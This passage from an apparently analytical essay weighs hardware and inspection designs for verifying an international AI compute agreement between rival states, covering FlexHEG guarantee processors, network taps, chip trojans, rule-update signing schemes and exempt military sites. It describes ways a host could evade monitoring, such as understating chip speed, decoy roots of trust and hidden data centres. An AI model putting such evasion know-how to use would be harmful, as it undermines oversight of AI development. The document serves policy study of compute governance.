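*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes adding a processor between the accelerator and everything else. If the host had certified this processor, the host could use it to stop unexpected messages. But the processor could read all the data going in and out of the accelerator, so a hidden function there would be worse than one almost anywhere else. The accelerator could also still signal through its power use.

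An open-source design would let both states examine the block without exposing a company's secrets. Ansari notes that the designers of the added processor recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are both open-source roots of trust. A root of trust performs the first security checks, on which all later checks depend. Anyone can study the designs, and the two states could test them together for years before a chip used them.

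An open design does not guarantee that a chip works as claimed. Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not properly connected to the parts it is supposed to control. Reviewers would have to trace its connections as well as scan the root of trust itself. They would also have to check who put the keys into each chip.

The two states could at least make the block easier to scan. Dorschel and colleagues found that designers could avoid all nine look-alike cell types in the 28-nanometre library while increasing the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A swapped-in cell would then look different from the one it replaced. If the block were a separate chip, the states could also use an older process with larger features. Photographing the 90-nanometre chip took about 34 hours, so one microscope could check ten chips of that size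 in about two weeks.

### When the host designs its own accelerators

A host that designs its own accelerators knows what the design is supposed to do and has an original layout to compare with its scans. The experiments on trojans apply much better to this case, because the main remaining danger is tampering at the factory. The host could also watch the manufacturing or use a factory it trusts, as the US Defense Department does through its Trusted Foundry Program. It would still have to check the design software and any circuits it bought from other companies.

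The inspector has the harder job when the host both supplies and operates the chips. Baker and colleagues say that hardware needs the most checking when it comes from an untrusted supplier and the host operates it. The host could add a way to run jobs without logging them, or understate the chip's speed. If the accelerators were twice as fast as declared, the host could perform twice as many operations in the same number of chip-hours. The inspector could measure the speed of sample chips, but the host might have slowed those down, so the inspector might need to scan the chips to be sure.

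The inspector would now ask for the full design, and the host would have to decide whether to reveal its own trade secrets. A host that had demanded complete files from the rival's company would find it hard to refuse. This situation may become more common. Ansari warns that advanced chipmaking could become less concentrated in a few companies as China builds up its own industry.

The inspector could rely less on the host's chips by using the separate monitoring devices described earlier, bought from suppliers it trusts. It could also run the same analysis on devices from several suppliers and compare the results, which would expose a backdoor unless every supplier had planted the same one.

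## Choosing a design that both sides can accept

Neither state can fully check an advanced accelerator that the other side designed, so they must decide how much their agreement should depend on what happens inside the chip. They could put the verification functions in the accelerator, in a second processor sealed in with it, or in separate devices around it. They could also leave the chips unmodified and rely on inspectors and informants. A host with a commercial cluster and a secret military site may need a different arrangement at each.

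### The four designs

An on-chip design relies entirely on the accelerator. Secure boot keeps approved system software in place, which signs attestation reports and workload certificates. The chip could also count its own operations. Ansari describes a version with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip. Together they would need at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block could stop part of the chip when a usage allowance ran out, so the host would have to certify 10,000 off switches. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary.

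FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) assigns this job to a guarantee processor, the added processor mentioned earlier. It sits between the accelerator and everything else, and encrypts and signs whatever leaves. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both chips and all their memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the secret keys, and it could also blow tiny fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

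An external design adds network taps and power sensors to ordinary servers, and the two sides test selected records in a trusted cluster. An inspection design needs even less equipment. Inspectors count the chips, install cameras to show that none leave, and talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit a building during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

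| | On-chip functions | FlexHEG | Taps and sensors | Inspections and personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the site | Signed reports and certificates | Short signed claims, such as "under the limit" | Hashes, meter readings and test verdicts | Chip counts and whatever people remember |
| What can enter | Nonces, firmware, perhaps licences | Firmware with new rules, perhaps licences | Monitoring devices, test programs and guards | Inspectors and cameras |
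| Who has to trust what | Both sides trust the accelerator | Both sides trust the guarantee processor and enclosure | Both sides trust the taps, or only simple optical parts in a low-trust version | Both sides trust the cameras and seals |
| What the inspector can miss | Work hidden by a flaw in the chip | Work on a device whose enclosure the host has defeated | Small jobs, and traffic inside a server | What the chips are running |
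| Readiness | Basic features exist, but treaty-grade ones need years | Needs research | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unsolved | Usable now |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and four more years to deploy them widely. FlexHEG might arrive sooner. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in April 2026 Ansari still placed such designs in the needs-research category, which is for ideas without working prototypes.

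### Enforcing rules without sending reports

FlexHEG would let a chip check compliance with a rule and report only the result. Suppose the agreement caps training runs at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. During the host's 90-day run, each guarantee processor would count its accelerator's operations and attach a signed receipt to the results it passed on. Other processors would add up the receipts, and at the end one of them would sign a statement that the run had stayed under the cap. The inspector would not learn the actual total, say 3.9 × 10²⁶, or how the host had divided the work.

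David Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, wanted to go further, with chips that would enforce agreed rules without sending any reports. No authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was, so the design would have suited a secret military site almost perfectly.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't distinguish someone looking for a software flaw to repair it from someone looking to exploit it. Nobody could justifiably trust the enclosures before they had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of them and would need a register of who owns them and where they are. States might also see binding rules as a violation of their sovereignty.

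Local checking can still replace a detailed log with a short statement, which protects the host much better against leaks. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might leave most AI computing largely untracked, though they expect some tracking in practice. But a chip that enforces rules can refuse to work, so the host would accept a greater risk of sabotage in return for sending fewer reports. FlexHEG can also run in a verification-only mode, in which the host always knows what it is proving and can refuse to prove it. That mode adds no new way to stop the chips, but a refusal would make the inspector suspicious.

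### Changing the rules

Rules for AI will need frequent changes, and whoever controls the changes controls the chips. Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme works as follows:

1. During assembly, each device receives the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs.
2. New rules arrive as a firmware update, which the device accepts only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and the device then locks.
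4. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

Requiring every signature protects the host, because nobody can impose a rule it opposes. It also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. The expiry date stops a state from quietly keeping old, looser rules after everyone else has updated. Extensions are meant to prevent one approver from threatening to let everybody's chips lock.

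An approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies. Chips could prove which version of the rules they are running, but a state could claim that those still on the old rules had been lost in transit. The devices that hold the approvers' keys could number every signature so that two conflicting versions could not both be valid, though this needs more research. The scheme could also require more signatures for an extension, but with three approvers and a majority rule, two could jointly refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

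With only two approvers, an extension can require one signature or both, with no compromise in between. If one is enough, the host can keep the old rules forever. If both are required, either state can lock all the chips within three months by refusing to sign. A refusal would lock that state's own chips too, unless it had secretly found a way around the mechanism. A host should therefore accept expiring rules only if the approvers include other states it can rely on.

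Aarne and Petrie propose further safeguards against abuse. States could limit the system to genuine threats to international security and write that limit into national law. A device whose rules had expired could keep running small jobs, as in the licence designs described earlier, instead of locking completely. The two sides could also agree that rules can only be loosened. If updates were not forced, for instance, the host would decline any that added restrictions. But the inspector could not then add a restriction when a new danger appeared, or make the host fix a security flaw.

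Instead of requiring unanimity, states could approve updates by a vote in which some have more votes than others. If a state had too few votes to block an update alone, the others could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip only that state used. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and suggest that smaller states could share one.

### The case against mutually trusted chips

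Baker and colleagues find that on-chip functions give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because every other method has to infer it from outside. They also find that these functions have the hardest security problems, because the same chip runs the work and reports on it. They count FlexHEG as a kind of network tap, so this criticism does not fully apply to it. Its guarantee processor could be simpler than an accelerator and come from a different supplier. But Ansari notes that the processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if the processor handled all its traffic.

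Supporters of a low-trust system argue that the two states don't need any chip that both trust. The gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could be one part of such a system. The inspector's taps send out only hashes of the traffic they record. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the taps send, and the host recalculates the hashes to confirm that the taps have added nothing. When the inspector picks a record to examine, the host loads the original into a secure room in its own building. Each state analyses it there on a computer it brought, and a result leaves only if the two computers agree.

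Some of this analysis needs fast accelerators, which are too complicated to trust. Each state could control one from a much simpler computer that it does trust. To check a job, the simple computer would give the accelerator the model and the inputs but withhold the host's declared result. A rigged accelerator could not copy a result it had never received, so it would have to do the calculation. The two states would have to jointly inspect only the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, which do no computing.

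A low-trust system also relies on the fact that a secret violation has to escape detection every time. If the inspector opens 3,000 random records and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false, assuming a false record never passes the check.

This argument is convincing for the monitoring equipment, but it depends on demanding conditions. Both computers have to reproduce the host's results exactly, or the two states will argue over harmless differences. The host would need to record details such as how many requests its chips had processed together, because these can slightly change the arithmetic. Someone also has to guard the equipment permanently. And the host would still be running accelerators that its rival designed. A low-trust system could stop these accelerators from leaking secrets through the taps, but they could still fail when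 they receive a hidden signal.

### Retrofitting, encryption and hidden sites

External devices are cheaper for chips the host already owns. If the on-chip functions had a permanent flaw, the host might have to replace its whole $3 billion cluster. Aarne and Petrie use 5% as an example of FlexHEG's overhead, rising to 10% if each bloc supplies its own version of the security components. That would be $150 million to $300 million for this cluster. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators would cost about $30 million, and fitting a tap to each of the 12,500 servers would cost another $30 million if each tap cost $2,400.

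The $2,400 is only an assumption, and it would not cover a tap that could record traffic between individual accelerators. Production could also be a bottleneck, because a sensor for every chip would mean making millions of them. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The two sides could use one sensor per server rack, but the measurements would be less precise. The comparison is closer for chips not yet built, because adding security blocks during design costs little.

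Encryption is less of an obstacle for the on-chip design and FlexHEG, which can examine data before encrypting it. With taps, the host could withhold its keys until the inspector picks a record, but it would have to hand over hashes of the keys in advance. Otherwise it might prepare traffic that decrypts to the real data with one key and to something innocent with another, which some common encryption methods allow. The two approaches are also hard to combine, because a guarantee processor encrypts everything that leaves its enclosure, and a tap outside could not read it without the keys.

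On-chip functions also leave the fewest gaps inside a known data centre. To save money, the two sides might put taps only around groups of 256 accelerators. The inspector would see data go in and results come out, but not the work in between. One group at 50% utilisation could reach the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days. It would need two and a half years to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Taps around groups are therefore much better suited to an agreement about very large models.

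None of these designs can find a data centre that the host has not declared. Rules built into new chips would still apply if someone moved the chips to a secret site, but older chips would not have them. Supporters of low-trust systems treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, and the usual answer is to track chips. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which inspectors would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. So even if states can manage without mutually trusted chips at declared data centres, they would still need a trustworthy count of the chips.

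### What the host could accept at the commercial cluster

Suppose the host also has 2,000 accelerators at a military site that its rival has not found. The table shows what a cautious host could accept at each place.

| Design | Commercial cluster of 100,000 | Secret site of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip functions | Yes, as extra evidence sent through the host's gateway, with no licences | Only for the host's own security, with no reports |
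| FlexHEG | Later, in verification-only mode | Perhaps one day, with rules that never expire |
| Taps and sensors | Yes, once both sides have tested them | No, because they need guards and visits |
| Inspections and personnel | Yes, immediately | No, but the host could reveal how many chips it has there |

Inspections are the easiest concession at the commercial cluster, because the building is already visible to satellites. Inspectors could count the chips but would learn little about what they were being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a way to learn more without looking at any code. Inspectors would check that the host had wired its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out of it. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the large volumes of data that chips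 exchange in training.

A group of 128 chips would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ operations by itself, and almost five years to reach 10²⁵. The host could accept groups of this size for the part of its cluster that answers customers' requests, but not for the whole cluster, because its own 90-day training run needs all 100,000 chips to work together.

Employees could reveal some of what the inspectors can't see. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly meet the inspector's staff in person, be able to report violations anonymously, and be rewarded for doing so. They counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, excluding Microsoft's staff. If each member of a team that size independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a vetted team of 20, it would be only 18%. AI could make such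 small teams more common by taking over much of the engineering. The host would mainly worry that an employee might reveal too much, so it should insist that interviews cover only an agreed list of questions.

Taps and sensors are probably the host's best long-term offer for this cluster. If the host installs a tap on a copy of the signal, the accelerators can keep running when the tap breaks. The host can also remove the devices if the agreement ends. The inspector would give up some precision, and Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably remain possible to evade both on-chip and external methods until research makes substantial progress. Until then, the inspector would have to rely mainly on inspections, with existing attestation as a supplement.

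### Why the secret site needs a different answer

Sending people to the military site would do more harm than sharing the data. A daily 32-byte hash reveals almost nothing by itself, but the inspector would believe it only if somebody guarded the tap that produced it. Guards and inspectors would learn the site's address, see its defences and meet its staff.

FlexHEG comes closest to solving this problem. A rule update can be the same file for every device, so the host could carry it into any building without revealing which one. The inspector would still worry about enclosures the host had held in private for years. The host could bring randomly chosen devices to an agreed building for examination, as it might for a location check. But the host could not accept rules that expire, because the rival could then stop the site's work during a war by withholding a signature.

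The host could also declare the site and hide only its purpose. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a biology laboratory that proves it is not training powerful AI models on its data, without revealing what it is doing. A military site could make a similar statement, if the host could also show that the data did not go elsewhere for training. Declaring the site would permanently reveal its location.

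### What a military exemption does to the agreement

The host will therefore probably ask to exempt the site. The effect of an exemption depends on what the agreement limits. At 50% utilisation, the site's 2,000 accelerators would take the following times to reach different limits on training.

| Limit on one training run | Time for 2,000 accelerators |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 116 days |
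| 10²⁶ operations | 3.2 years |

Under the strictest limit, the exemption would make the agreement almost meaningless. Better monitoring at the commercial cluster would not help, because a host that wanted to cheat would cheat at the exempt site. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that verification is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is. Under a limit of 10²⁶, an inspector could reasonably tolerate the exempt site, since the inspector would have three years to notice a problem or renegotiate.

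If the two sides wanted an exempt site to need at least a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, they could allow it about 630 accelerators of this speed. They should write the allowance in operations per second rather than chips, because newer chips would otherwise enlarge it. They would also have to consider the site and the commercial cluster together, since a host could do part of a forbidden training run at each. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part at half the overall limit.

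An allowance is of little use if the inspector can't check it. In the example, the supplier's records would show 102,000 accelerators sold, and inspectors would count 100,000 at the commercial cluster. The host would have to acknowledge the other 2,000, but not say where they were or what they were used for. If the host made its own chips, the inspector would also need to monitor the factories.

Limiting the number of chips doesn't control which models run on them. The host could train a model at the commercial cluster while the inspector watches, then copy it to the military site and adapt it for weapons. FlexHEG could prevent this by encrypting the weights so that only approved devices could read them. The encryption would also protect the host's model from theft, but the host would probably refuse it because it would keep its own armed forces from using the model.

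If the agreement is meant to limit military AI, exempting military sites leaves out what the inspector most wants to check. Aarne and Petrie consider putting FlexHEG devices into weapons such as drones, so that a state could prove that certain decisions require human approval. They call the idea speculative. A state might replace the chip when a war began, and the inspector could hardly confirm that the chip was properly installed without learning about the rest of the weapon.

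### How reciprocity changes the answer

A host can accept more if its rival has to accept the same, but identical rules don't always have equal effects.

Exemptions, for example, should allow each state the same amount of computing power, not the same percentage of what it owns. If the rival had one million accelerators and each state could exempt 2%, the host would get its 2,000 and the rival would get 20,000. The rival's exempt chips could reach 10²⁵ operations in 12 days, while the host's would take 116. Even equal allowances would favour the state with better intelligence services, because it would be more likely to find the other's hidden site.

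Reciprocity also strengthens the case for external devices. If both states used on-chip functions, one state's industry would still have designed the chips used by both. With taps and sensors, each state could supply the monitors for the other's data centres and examine the ones it received, so the two states would face much more similar risks.

It might improve FlexHEG too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give both a reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licensing function and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips. Instead, both blocs would have to review a single processor design, or each could supply a processor for every device.

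Under export controls, the host gets nothing in return. It might still accept a yes-or-no location check for its commercial chips, but it should keep the rival's chips out of the secret site and use its own there, even if they are slower.
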